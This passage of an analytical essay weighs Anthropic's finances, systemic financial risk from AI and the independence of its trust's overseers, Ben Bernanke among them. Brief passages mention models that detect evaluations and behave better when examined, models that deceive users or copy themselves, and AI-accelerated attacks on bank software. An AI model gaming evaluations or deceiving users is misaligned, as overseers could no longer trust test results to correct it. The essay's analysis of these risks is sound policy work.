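| 30% lower | $47 billion | $250 billion | Spring 2030 |
| 50% lower | $34 billion | $307 billion | Autumn 2029 |

Anthropic could therefore survive a bad year or two, but not a lasting slump under its present contracts. Salaries and other expenses would make the money run out sooner, but Broadcom's notes would postpone some payments, and Anthropic could cancel some contracts. Tully found that about 70% of the value of a $630 billion group of its contracts could not be cancelled, which leaves roughly $190 billion that might be negotiable. Anthropic could also rent out spare capacity, but if demand for AI had fallen everywhere, its competitors would be trying to do the same.

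At a conference in December 2025, Dario Amodei described how Anthropic tries to avoid this. He said that buying too little compute would send customers to competitors, while buying too much could leave the company unable to pay, so it plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it expects. Revenue should then turn out lower than planned only about one time in ten. Anthropic has since signed some of its largest contracts, including the one with Broadcom in March 2026.

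Planning for a bad case protects a company from its own bad luck better than it protects the financial system. If businesses decide that AI isn't worth the price, Anthropic, OpenAI and their suppliers will all have a one-in-ten bad year at the same time. Each may have a sensible plan to cut spending or sell capacity, but the plans may fail because everyone carries them out at once. Bernanke's financial accelerator works through the same kind of feedback, and he is well qualified to ask whether Anthropic's forecast allows for it.

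He could also warn about moral hazard. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the US government might provide a "backstop" for AI financing, then withdrew the suggestion after criticism. If lenders expect a rescue anyway, they may lend carelessly, as Lehman's lenders perhaps did after the rescue of Bear Stearns.

Anthropic's compute bills can also affect its decisions about safety. The company owes nearly $18 billion for compute in an average quarter of the coming year. If it postponed a new model for three months to fix a safety problem, it would still owe that money and would lose whatever the model would have earned in that time. A trustee who understands the company's finances is better placed to notice when the bills are influencing a safety decision.

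### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Investors began to doubt the boom while Anthropic was preparing to go public. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Chip stocks lost about a quarter of their value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). In the week Anthropic listed, companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices partly recovered the following week.

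Anthropic's own shares closed 17% above their offer price on the first day, even though US indexes reached seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors were evidently still willing to buy shares in an AI developer, at least a well-known one.

A fall in share prices doesn't have to cause a financial crisis, as the mild recession after the internet boom showed. In October 2025, Kristalina Georgieva, managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said that share valuations were heading toward the levels of that boom 25 years earlier. AI companies and their suppliers now depend more on debt, so the internet boom becomes a less reassuring precedent each year.

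The Bank of England found that some hedge funds had amplified the fall in share prices by reducing their borrowing, but that other markets had so far suffered little. It warned that in a more severe fall, investors who had lost money on shares might have to sell government bonds to repay their lenders. In August the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, published a letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also the governor of the Bank of England. Bailey said that growing leverage, high valuations and optimism about AI could together make a market correction worse (FSB, 2026).

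Bernanke missed the housing bubble, which is a reason not to rely on him to say when the AI boom will end. But an overseer can ask who would bear the losses on AI debt, and how much they have borrowed, without predicting share prices. Bernanke later asked the same questions about subprime loans.

### How could a model cause a bank run?

Banks run on software that other companies wrote, and all large programs contain undiscovered flaws. Finding a serious flaw and turning it into a working attack used to take skilled people weeks or months. A capable AI model can do both much faster. Banks can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems, but repairing a flaw takes longer than finding it, because somebody has to write a fix, test it and install it on thousands of machines without interrupting payments. A bad fix can also cause an outage.

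*Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), calls this loss of time a "collapse of defensive time buffers". It also covers common exposures. If 50 banks use the same database program, an attacker who finds one flaw in it may be able to attack all 50.

The damage from an attack on one bank can also spread through payments. Banks often use money they expect to receive in the morning to make payments in the afternoon. If a large bank can't send what it owes, other banks may run short even though they weren't attacked. Customers who can't see their balances may then rush to withdraw money from banks that still work.

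Something like the first part of this happened by accident in November 1985. A software fault stopped the Bank of New York from delivering government securities it had sold, so it couldn't collect payment for them but still had to pay for incoming securities. The Fed lent it more than $20 billion overnight. Lending worked because the bank was sound and had plenty of collateral. It would have worked less well if attackers had corrupted the bank's records, because nobody could have been sure what the bank owned or owed.

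In *Clearing and Settlement during the Crash* (1990), Bernanke examined how trades nearly failed to settle after the stock market crash of October 1987, and credited the Fed with protecting the system that handled them. That work would help him judge what an outage at a payment system might do, but not how likely Claude is to cause one.

### What regulators did about Mythos

In April 2026, when the US Treasury secretary called in bank chiefs over Anthropic's Mythos model, Bailey said the model could "crack the whole cyber risk world open". *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026), a paper from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, describes this episode as the first time that financial regulators around the world had in effect treated an AI developer as important to the whole financial system.

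The FSB began collecting what its members knew about the model. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada and head of the FSB's risk-monitoring work, said officials still had "work to do" to compare the threat with others such as private credit and the energy crisis, according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). In May, Business Today (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic would brief the FSB's members at Bailey's request. A voluntary briefing is better than none, but regulators were depending on the company to tell them how dangerous its own product was.

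Bailey went further in his August letter, writing that advanced AI might change the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* reported. He was especially concerned about services that many banks buy from a few suppliers. He asked financial firms to make sure they could recover from attacks, and governments to support the safe release of models. Bank regulators have a lot of power over how banks protect themselves, but usually very little over when an AI developer releases a model.

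Banco de España (2026), Spain's central bank, called it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI, and noted that banks would have to make decisions faster to benefit from it in their defenses. Limiting Mythos to selected companies also gives only temporary protection. Anthropic could do this because it ran the model on computers it controlled, but anyone can download and run an open-weight model. In November the Bank of England warned about open-weight models because users can more easily disable their safeguards.

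### When many firms use the same model

Banks already use AI widely. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* reports that about 90% of large euro-area banks use it, as did 75% of UK financial firms in 2024. That year, the three largest outside suppliers provided 44% of the models that UK firms obtained from third parties, up from 18% in 2022. Firms built most of their AI systems themselves at the time, so the 44% figure overstates how much they depended on those suppliers.

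A model that many banks share can be more dangerous than a less accurate one that only a single bank uses. Suppose each of ten banks has a 5% chance in any year of badly misjudging a certain kind of loan. If the banks make their judgments independently, the chance that at least five of them err in the same year is about one in 16,000. If all ten rely on one model with the same 5% chance of error, the chance that they all err in the same year is one in 20. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but with the shared model the banks make them in the same year.

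Something similar contributed to the 2008 crisis. Investors worldwide relied on three credit rating agencies to judge mortgage securities, and the agencies' models gave too little weight to a nationwide fall in house prices. When prices did fall, thousands of investors discovered the same mistake at about the same time.

Many funds may also sell at once if they ask similar models how to respond to bad news. Falling prices could then force funds that had borrowed to sell too, as they forced dealers to in 2008. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that AI-driven investment funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while typical actively managed share funds took more than a year. It also found signs that the AI-driven funds sold together in March 2020, when the pandemic hit markets. These funds were small and used older kinds of AI, so the evidence is only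 suggestive.

Two banks using Claude may still make different decisions, because they may give it different data and instructions, and people may overrule it. The risk depends on how much freedom firms give their AI systems. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) shows that committee members expected risks to increase, perhaps quickly, as firms adopted more advanced AI. They asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets, where an agent could move money before anyone had checked its reasoning.

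Anthropic might be able to use its records to warn regulators if, for example, half of a country's large banks had given Claude the same task, which no single bank could see.

### Which crisis tools carry over?

After 2008, regulators tried to map who owed what to whom, because uncertainty about hidden losses had made lenders wary of all borrowers. A similar map for AI would show who finances and supplies each developer, and which important services would stop if its models failed. The Financial Stability Board suggested ways to measure part of this in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), including how heavily financial firms depend on particular suppliers.

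Investors can't work out from public filings who would lose what in a crisis, but trustees can ask the company directly. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. Akamai, a cloud company, disclosed a deal worth about $11.6 billion that the prospectus doesn't mention by name. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes also differed by $15.7 billion. These gaps may be legal, since disclosure rules and valuation methods differ.

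Stress tests like those of 2009 would work well for Anthropic's finances. The company could publish the low-growth case Amodei described, showing how far revenue would have to fall before the company broke its contracts. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) called for AI-specific stress tests of financial firms. A useful test might cover what each bank would do if its main AI supplier went offline for a week.

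AI developers also test their models. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) proposed that developers check a model for dangerous abilities, and for a tendency to use them harmfully, before training it further or releasing it. This resembles a bank stress test, except that a model, unlike a loan, might behave better because it is being examined. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could often distinguish a test from ordinary use. A good result is therefore less reassuring than a bank's pass in the 2009 stress tests. Examiners in 2009 also had much better data on how loans go bad than AI developers have on how models fail.

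Banks must finance part of their lending with shareholders' money, which takes the first losses. The best counterpart to this capital buffer for an AI developer depends on which losses it is supposed to absorb. A cash reserve could cover the developer's unpaid bills. For harm to other people, Weil (2024) proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that developers be required to carry liability insurance and pay punitive damages when they narrowly avoid a catastrophe. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect a developer's safety measures. But insurance can't compensate people if a disaster leaves nobody able to pay claims or collect on them.

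For AI, a safety margin may be a closer match to bank capital than money is. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required tests each time the effective computing power behind a model grew fourfold. It also required a sixfold buffer between the level that triggered a warning and the level it considered dangerous. Like bank capital, the buffer allowed for errors in measurement. However, regulators can set capital requirements using records of thousands of bank failures, and nobody has comparable records for dangerous AI.

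Legal authority is the tool that Bernanke's experience most strongly supports. He and Ball disagree about whether the Fed had the power to save Lehman, but few people think that question should have been left to a weekend. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio et al., 2024) argued that governments should be ready to license the most capable models and to halt their development or release if they show worrying abilities. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

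The US government had no comparable rule in June 2026. It used export controls, which are designed mainly to keep technology from foreign buyers, on Anthropic's Fable 5 model and lifted them within weeks. Permanent authority would give companies clearer rules, but officials could misuse it. That danger is real, since Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court that year over a different attempt to pressure the company. Congress could limit the authority, as it limited the Fed's emergency lending in 2010.

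### Where the comparison fails

A central bank can stop a run, sometimes just by promising to lend, because fear is much of the problem. The loans and buildings behind a sound bank's deposits may be worth almost as much a week after the run as before it.

Restoring confidence can stop a bank run when the bank's assets are sound, but after an AI accident the underlying system may itself be unsound. If thieves steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or a developer publishes them, they can be copied as easily as any other file. A regulator can order a recall, but it can't delete copies on computers it doesn't know about. And if a model has learned to deceive its users, restoring their confidence in it makes things worse.

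Some AI accidents are easier to reverse than financial crises. A developer that runs a model only on computers it controls can switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable in June. That is a more direct remedy than any central bank has for a failing bank, provided the developer notices the problem in time and the model hasn't already done lasting damage. Switching off a widely used model could also disrupt any hospitals, banks and software companies that depend on it.

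These differences make Bernanke's experience a poor guide to how long officials can wait. The Fed was slow to act in 2007 but still ended the panic in 2008, at great expense. If a model can copy itself or help someone build a weapon, acting a year late might be no better than not acting. People who work on nuclear safety or dangerous viruses have more experience with irreversible accidents, and a model's developers are more likely to understand how it could go wrong.

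Preparation still helps, perhaps more than in finance, because there may be no rescue afterward. Officials need to know which services depend on a model, who can order a developer to switch it off, and what those services will do instead. Since 2010, US law has required the largest banks to write "living wills" explaining how they could fail without bringing down the financial system. A living will for an AI developer could name who would guard its models' weights if it ran out of money, and who would pay for that security while creditors argued over the remaining assets.

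## Do expert and independent overseers make a company safer?

Expert overseers can make a company safer, but research on banks suggests this depends on whose interests they serve and how much authority they have. Before 2008, US banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk and did worse in the crisis. Banks with powerful risk managers did better. Bernanke has less authority than a bank director, since he can only advise Anthropic and help choose the people who oversee it. None of the trustees specializes in AI safety. The trustees also serve shorter terms than Fed governors and disclose much less.

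### How a trustee's view could reach a decision

Suppose Bernanke thinks Anthropic should postpone releasing a model because banks need more time to repair the software flaws it can find. His simplest option is to tell Dario Amodei or the board. That may be enough, but they don't have to follow his advice. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus expressly denies trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

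Overseers also have to give their advice before the company decides. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a more dangerous model had good enough safeguards. They had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Trust before going ahead, but they didn't need approval from either. Anthropic has since revised the policy. If the trustees still learn of a release only after that decision, they may have very little time to object.

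If Amodei rejects the advice, Bernanke needs the support of other trustees. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trustees choose new trustees by majority vote. They presumably choose directors the same way, so with four trustees in office, Bernanke would have to persuade two of the other three. The three could then elect a director who shares their view or remove one who doesn't.

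This takes time. The Trust apparently elected nobody in Bernanke's first three and a half months, although it had a vacant board seat that loops urged it to fill. Anthropic can release a model in much less time. Zinner also found that one of the Trust's four seats needs additional approval. If the founders or the board give that approval, the trustees can fill only three of the seven seats by themselves.

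The trustees then need the directors to agree with them. Delaware law expects directors to use their own judgment, so the trustees can't tell them how to vote. If the other three directors oppose a delay, all four Trust directors must support it. If each has an 80% chance of siding with the trustees and decides independently, the chance that all four do so is about 41%. At 90% each, it is about 66%. Directors who discuss a question together will agree more often than this, but a single dissent among the four would still defeat the delay.

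The board also depends on executives, who decide which test results to show it and which options to propose, and who carry out its decisions. A director who doesn't know that a model behaved strangely in testing can't ask for a delay because of it.

Trustees may also hold back because they fear losing their powers. In 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, argued that stockholders' ability to override the Trust could deter trustees even if nobody used it. The concern was large investors such as Amazon and Google. Zinner put their stakes at 14.6% and 13.4%, but they are less of a threat now because their shares carry no vote on general matters. Today, a cautious trustee would have to worry about the founders and employees instead.

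The trustees can therefore influence slow decisions more easily than urgent ones. Over several years, they could build a board that appoints a cautious chief executive or protects the budget for safety research. They would struggle to stop a release planned for next week unless the directors already agreed with them.

### What happened at banks with expert directors

The 2008 crisis let economists compare banks with different kinds of overseers. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) studied independent directors at US bank holding companies. They counted directors with experience in banking, corporate finance or investing as experts, along with professors in fields such as finance and economics, so Bernanke would have qualified.

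Banks with a larger share of these experts took more risk before the crisis, as measured by both their balance sheets and their share prices. They performed slightly better during the boom and much worse when it ended. The experts probably understood that shareholders could profit from risk and supported taking it. The economists also tested whether powerful chief executives had chosen experts who would approve whatever they wanted to do, and found that this didn't explain the results.

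Expert directors may also use their expertise to serve an outside employer. Güner, Malmendier and Tate (2008), in *Financial Expertise of Directors*, followed 282 large US companies from 1988 to 2001. When commercial bankers joined a board, the company raised more outside money. But the extra money went mainly to companies with good credit and poor investment opportunities. Banks like lending to such companies, but shareholders have reason to worry about how the money will be used. Companies with investment bankers on their boards issued larger bonds and made worse acquisitions. The bankers clearly influenced decisions, but shareholders didn't necessarily benefit.

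Independence from management doesn't guarantee good results for shareholders either. *Corporate Governance in the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) compared 296 financial firms in 30 countries and found that those with more independent boards had worse stock returns during the crisis, partly because they raised more new capital. New capital dilutes existing shareholders, but it protects lenders and makes a taxpayer-funded rescue less likely.

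Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) found more encouraging results in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They built an index of how much power risk managers had at more than 70 large US bank holding companies. The index included whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how their pay compared with the chief executive's, and whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance. Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it. Their shares lost less on their worst days, and their profits held up better.

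These are correlations, so they don't prove that powerful risk managers made the banks safer. A cautious bank might pay its risk officer well and also make safer loans, with neither causing the other. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out statistically using data from 1995 to 2010, but the banks didn't assign risk managers at random.

Boards in all four studies had more direct authority than the Trust. The German supervisory board is a closer match, because it appoints and dismisses a company's top managers but may not manage the company itself. *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence* (Hau and Thum, 2009) examined the careers of nearly 600 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks. Banks whose board members had less experience in finance lost more in the crisis. This suggests that expertise can matter even for overseers who don't manage. However, the least experienced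 boards were mostly at state-owned banks, which had other weaknesses, such as years of cheap borrowing under government guarantees.

The Trust is one step further from management than a German supervisory board, because trustees choose the directors who choose the chief executive. Any effect of Bernanke's expertise is therefore likely to be weaker than these studies found, unless Anthropic's leaders often ask for his advice.

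The Trust has one advantage over the bank boards that Minton and colleagues studied. The experts on those boards worked for shareholders, who gained from risk while lenders and taxpayers bore part of the losses. Trustees own no Anthropic stock and have a duty to consider the public. An expert with those incentives might use the same knowledge to reduce risk.

Ellul and Yerramilli's findings suggest that the trustees could usefully ask how much power the people responsible for safety have inside Anthropic. In October 2024 the company made Jared Kaplan its Responsible Scaling Officer. As a co-founder and the chief science officer, Kaplan had the standing to be heard. But he wasn't independent of management, and he is one of the seven people who now control the Class F share. A bank's risk officer would not normally be one of its controlling owners.

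### Larry Summers at OpenAI

Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, is the best precedent for an eminent economist overseeing an AI developer. He joined OpenAI's board in November 2023 as part of the deal that brought Sam Altman back as chief executive, and stayed for two years.

Summers's clearest influence was on OpenAI's leadership. He and the board's chair, Bret Taylor, oversaw a law firm's review of why the previous board had fired Altman. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firing had resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then regained his board seat. When two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, wrote in *The Economist* that OpenAI could not reliably govern itself, Summers and Taylor published a reply defending the company.

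It is much harder to find a decision that Summers changed because he was an economist. He often spoke in public about AI and jobs, but OpenAI published no account of his advice to the board. He wasn't on the safety and security committee that OpenAI set up in May 2024. He was on the board when the company restructured its business in October 2025, but his part in that decision isn't public. The influence of the attorneys general of Delaware and California is easier to see, because they announced the conditions they obtained, including protections for the safety committee's authority.

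Boards deliberate in private, so Summers may have had more influence than the public record shows. But he had a vote on OpenAI's board, and Bernanke doesn't have one at Anthropic. If outsiders can't identify what a voting director contributed in two years, they will probably find it even harder to judge an adviser's contribution.

A company that gains credibility from a famous overseer can also lose it for reasons the company doesn't control. Summers, for example, resigned in November 2025 after a House committee released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The correspondence had nothing to do with his work at OpenAI.

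### The missing safety expertise

Two of the first five trustees knew a lot about AI risk. Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training language models on human feedback, and Jason Matheny had run a US intelligence research agency and founded a think tank on technology and security. Matheny left within months because of a possible conflict of interest. Christiano left in 2024 to join the US government's new AI Safety Institute.

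At the end of May 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* noted that nobody had replaced the two AI safety experts who had left the Trust. It warned that losing both might be "quite concerning" if the Trust didn't find others. Every trustee appointed since has come from outside AI safety.

After the prospectus appeared, Mowshowitz concluded that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The criticism matters more because he also expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left. The trustees, who can rely on the founders' technical knowledge today, would then have to judge the technology without it.

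A model might fail to produce instructions for a biological weapon in a safety test because it doesn't know how to make one, because it knows but is refusing, or because the testers asked in the wrong way. Bernanke could ask which explanation is right and insist on an answer before voting on a director. But he would have to trust somebody else to judge the answer, and the people best able to explain it often work for Anthropic.

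Anthropic's annual Public Benefit Report makes it more obvious that none of the trustees works in AI safety. The first of the five goals it sets for the company is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", and it ends with comments from the trustees. Readers might take those comments as an independent check on Anthropic's technical progress.

Defenders of the Trust can reasonably reply that trustees choose directors rather than test models, and that people often choose experts in fields outside their own. Presidents who have never studied economics, for example, appoint Fed chairs. Trustees can also use company resources to consult specialists, under the rules Morley and colleagues described. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will accept "embedded evaluators", outside testers who work inside the company. The trustees could ask to hear from them without Anthropic's managers in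 the room.

Christopher Stubbs's background supports this reply. Kahn reported that Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defense and technology. Its members often study problems outside their own specialties, which is good preparation for questioning AI researchers. A physicist like Stubbs can also tell when an experiment is too small or badly designed to support its conclusion.

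But the trustees have not used their power over directors to make up for the gap. None of the directors they are known or thought to have elected is an AI safety researcher. Vas Narasimhan of Novartis comes closest to relevant experience, because a drug company must convince regulators that a medicine is safe before selling it. The vacant seat would suit someone who can interpret a model evaluation without help.

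It is hard to find an overseer who is both expert and independent, because AI safety is a small field in which many researchers have worked together. Christiano worked with Dario Amodei at OpenAI, and in 2017 they published a well-known paper on human feedback with Tom Brown, who later co-founded Anthropic. An outsider like Bernanke has fewer of these ties but knows less about the technology. A trust with five members can include both experts and outsiders, as this one did until 2024.

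### How independent are the trustees?

Summers also helped produce some of the best-known evidence for independent central banks. In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, Alesina and Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Countries with more independent central banks had much lower inflation and grew about as fast as the others. The economist Adam Posen later questioned whether independence caused the lower inflation. He argued that countries where banks and other financial firms strongly opposed inflation were more likely both to make their central banks independent and to keep inflation low.

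A central bank needs independence because politicians may want lower interest rates before an election, even if inflation rises afterward. Anthropic's managers face a similar temptation to release a profitable model now and deal with its dangers later. The trustees are supposed to keep them from giving in to it, but the trustees' protections differ from those of the Fed's governors.

| | Fed governors | Anthropic's trustees |
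| --- | --- | --- |
| Term | 14 years, or four as chair | One year, renewable without limit |
| Who chooses them | The president, with the Senate's consent | The existing trustees, after consulting the company |
| How they can lose the job early | The president can remove them only "for cause" | Their short terms let colleagues replace them within a year |
| Record of decisions | Minutes of rate-setting meetings after three weeks, transcripts after about five years | Private deliberations |
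| Public account | The chair testifies to Congress twice a year | A commentary in Anthropic's annual report |
| Financial interests | Public disclosures and strict limits on investments | No equity in Anthropic |

Zinner reported that the final prospectus confirmed the trustees' one-year terms. An annual vote makes it easy to replace a trustee who does little work, but also one who causes trouble. As Fed chair, Bernanke could make himself unpopular knowing that his term had years to run, whereas at Anthropic he may need his colleagues' support again next July.

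Bernanke's fellow trustees, not the company's managers, have the main say over whether he is renewed, so Anthropic can't simply refuse to renew a difficult trustee. It can still make its preferences known, because the trustees must consult it. Zinner found that they must also notify the board's nominating and governance committee before making appointments, and Daniela Amodei was due to sit on that committee.

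Legal protection doesn't always work in practice. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) examined up to 72 countries and found that strong legal protection was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often the head of the central bank changed was a better predictor of inflation, because governments could push governors out whatever the law said. Even in the United States, President Trump tried to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook in August 2025, and she went to court to keep her job.

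Five of the nine people who have served on the Trust since 2023 had left by October 2026. The known reasons don't suggest that Anthropic forced anyone to leave. But frequent departures weaken an overseer, because each new trustee has to learn how the company works and which executives answer candidly.

The Fed also pays its own expenses, mostly from interest on its bonds, so Congress can't punish it by cutting its budget. But the trustees depend on Anthropic for information and resources. A company that wanted to weaken them could send documents late and leave out the most useful ones, without changing the law or even its charter.

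The trustees also disclose far less than the Fed does. Anyone can read the Fed's minutes to see what its policymakers argued about, or compare the chair's testimony with later decisions. Nobody outside Anthropic can do either for the Trust. Some secrecy makes sense, because a published discussion of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. But the Fed also handles sensitive information, and it protects it by delaying publication. The trustees could say how often they met and which broad subjects they discussed, and publish any formal objection once it could do no harm.

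The Fed also has goals that outsiders can check. If inflation is 5%, anyone can see that the Fed has missed its 2% target. The Trust's purpose is much harder to measure. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, experts said that Anthropic's structure gives it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, thought the "real test" would come when the public benefit became costly. Outsiders could then see whether the trustees accepted lower profits, if Anthropic disclosed that they had faced the choice.

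### A trustee who became an executive

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went from overseeing Anthropic's managers to being one of them in just over six months, becoming the company's chief global affairs officer in August 2026. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's disputes with the US government as the background to his new job.

The move has an innocent explanation. When Cuéllar became a trustee, Anthropic said he had already announced plans to step down as president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, so he would need, or at least have time for, a new job. He also knew a great deal about law and diplomacy when Anthropic urgently needed expertise in both. Nothing published suggests that he was lenient with the company to get the job.

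The effect on other trustees is more worrying. Anthropic is one of the most valuable companies in the world and can offer its executives stock. If trustees can take jobs there as soon as they leave the Trust, the ban on owning equity protects their judgment only while they don't want to work for the company. A trustee who hoped for a job would have a reason to avoid conflict with the people who could offer one.

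US law addresses this problem at the Fed. A governor who leaves before the end of a term generally must wait two years before working for a bank that belongs to the Federal Reserve System. Anthropic could adopt a similar rule for trustees, even if the wait were only a year. Some good candidates might then refuse to join, but the rule would show the public that trustees aren't using their seats to get their next jobs.

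Stubbs had a milder connection to the company. As Harvard's AI adviser, he had helped its Faculty of Arts and Sciences get access to Claude and other models, according to The Harvard Crimson. He left that job shortly before joining the Trust but stayed on the faculty's committee on generative AI. If the committee helps Harvard choose AI tools, he should probably step aside when it discusses Anthropic's products.

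### Does Bernanke still advise investment firms?

In April 2015, a little over a year after leaving the Fed, Bernanke became a senior adviser to Citadel, a large hedge fund company, and to Pimco, one of the world's biggest bond investors. He told *The New York Times* that he understood public concern about officials moving to Wall Street. He said that he had chosen Citadel partly because the Fed didn't regulate it, and that he would not lobby.

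It is unclear whether Bernanke still advises Citadel or Pimco. In its July 2026 announcement, Anthropic described him as a distinguished fellow at the Brookings Institution and a former Fed chair, and didn't mention either firm. But companies often leave jobs out of short biographies, so the omission doesn't show that he has stopped advising them.

The answer matters more now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly. Citadel buys and sells shares for profit, and a trustee may learn about a delayed model or a lost customer before investors do. Securities law already forbids a trustee from passing on such information for trading. But a trustee who advises Citadel may find it hard to discuss the outlook for AI without using what he knows, even if he never mentions Anthropic.

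Pimco has a more direct interest in how fast AI developers grow, because it lends money to build data centers. In October 2025 it was the main lender in a financing of about $27 billion for a Meta data center in Louisiana. A firm with loans like that would lose money if AI developers sharply cut spending on computing. If Bernanke were still advising Pimco, he would have a possible conflict of interest on how fast AI developers should grow, the question where his knowledge of financial crises is most useful to Anthropic.

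Anthropic's rule about equity doesn't cover trustees' indirect financial interests. The prospectus calls the trustees "financially disinterested", which leaves open whether they may own Anthropic shares through an investment fund. Owning an ordinary index fund would create little conflict of interest. If Anthropic made up 2% of the fund, a trustee with $1 million in it would indirectly own $20,000 of the company's stock. Regular pay from a hedge fund that had bet heavily on Anthropic or its rivals would create a much larger conflict.

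Neither the July announcement nor Anthropic's 2023 description of the Trust gives a rule on trustees' outside jobs or on when they must step aside from a discussion. If a detailed rule exists, it is most likely in the trust agreement that Anthropic filed with the prospectus. Matheny's departure over a possible conflict of interest suggests that the trustees or the company had some standard in 2023, at least an informal one.

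Disclosure matters as much as ethics rules, as the Fed learned in 2021. The presidents of its Dallas and Boston banks resigned after reporters read their financial disclosures and found that they had traded actively during the pandemic. Both said they had followed the Fed's ethics rules. The Fed then barred its senior officials from buying individual shares. If Anthropic published a yearly list of each trustee's paid jobs and large investments, outsiders could check for similar problems and would no longer have to guess at Bernanke's current position at Citadel and Pimco.
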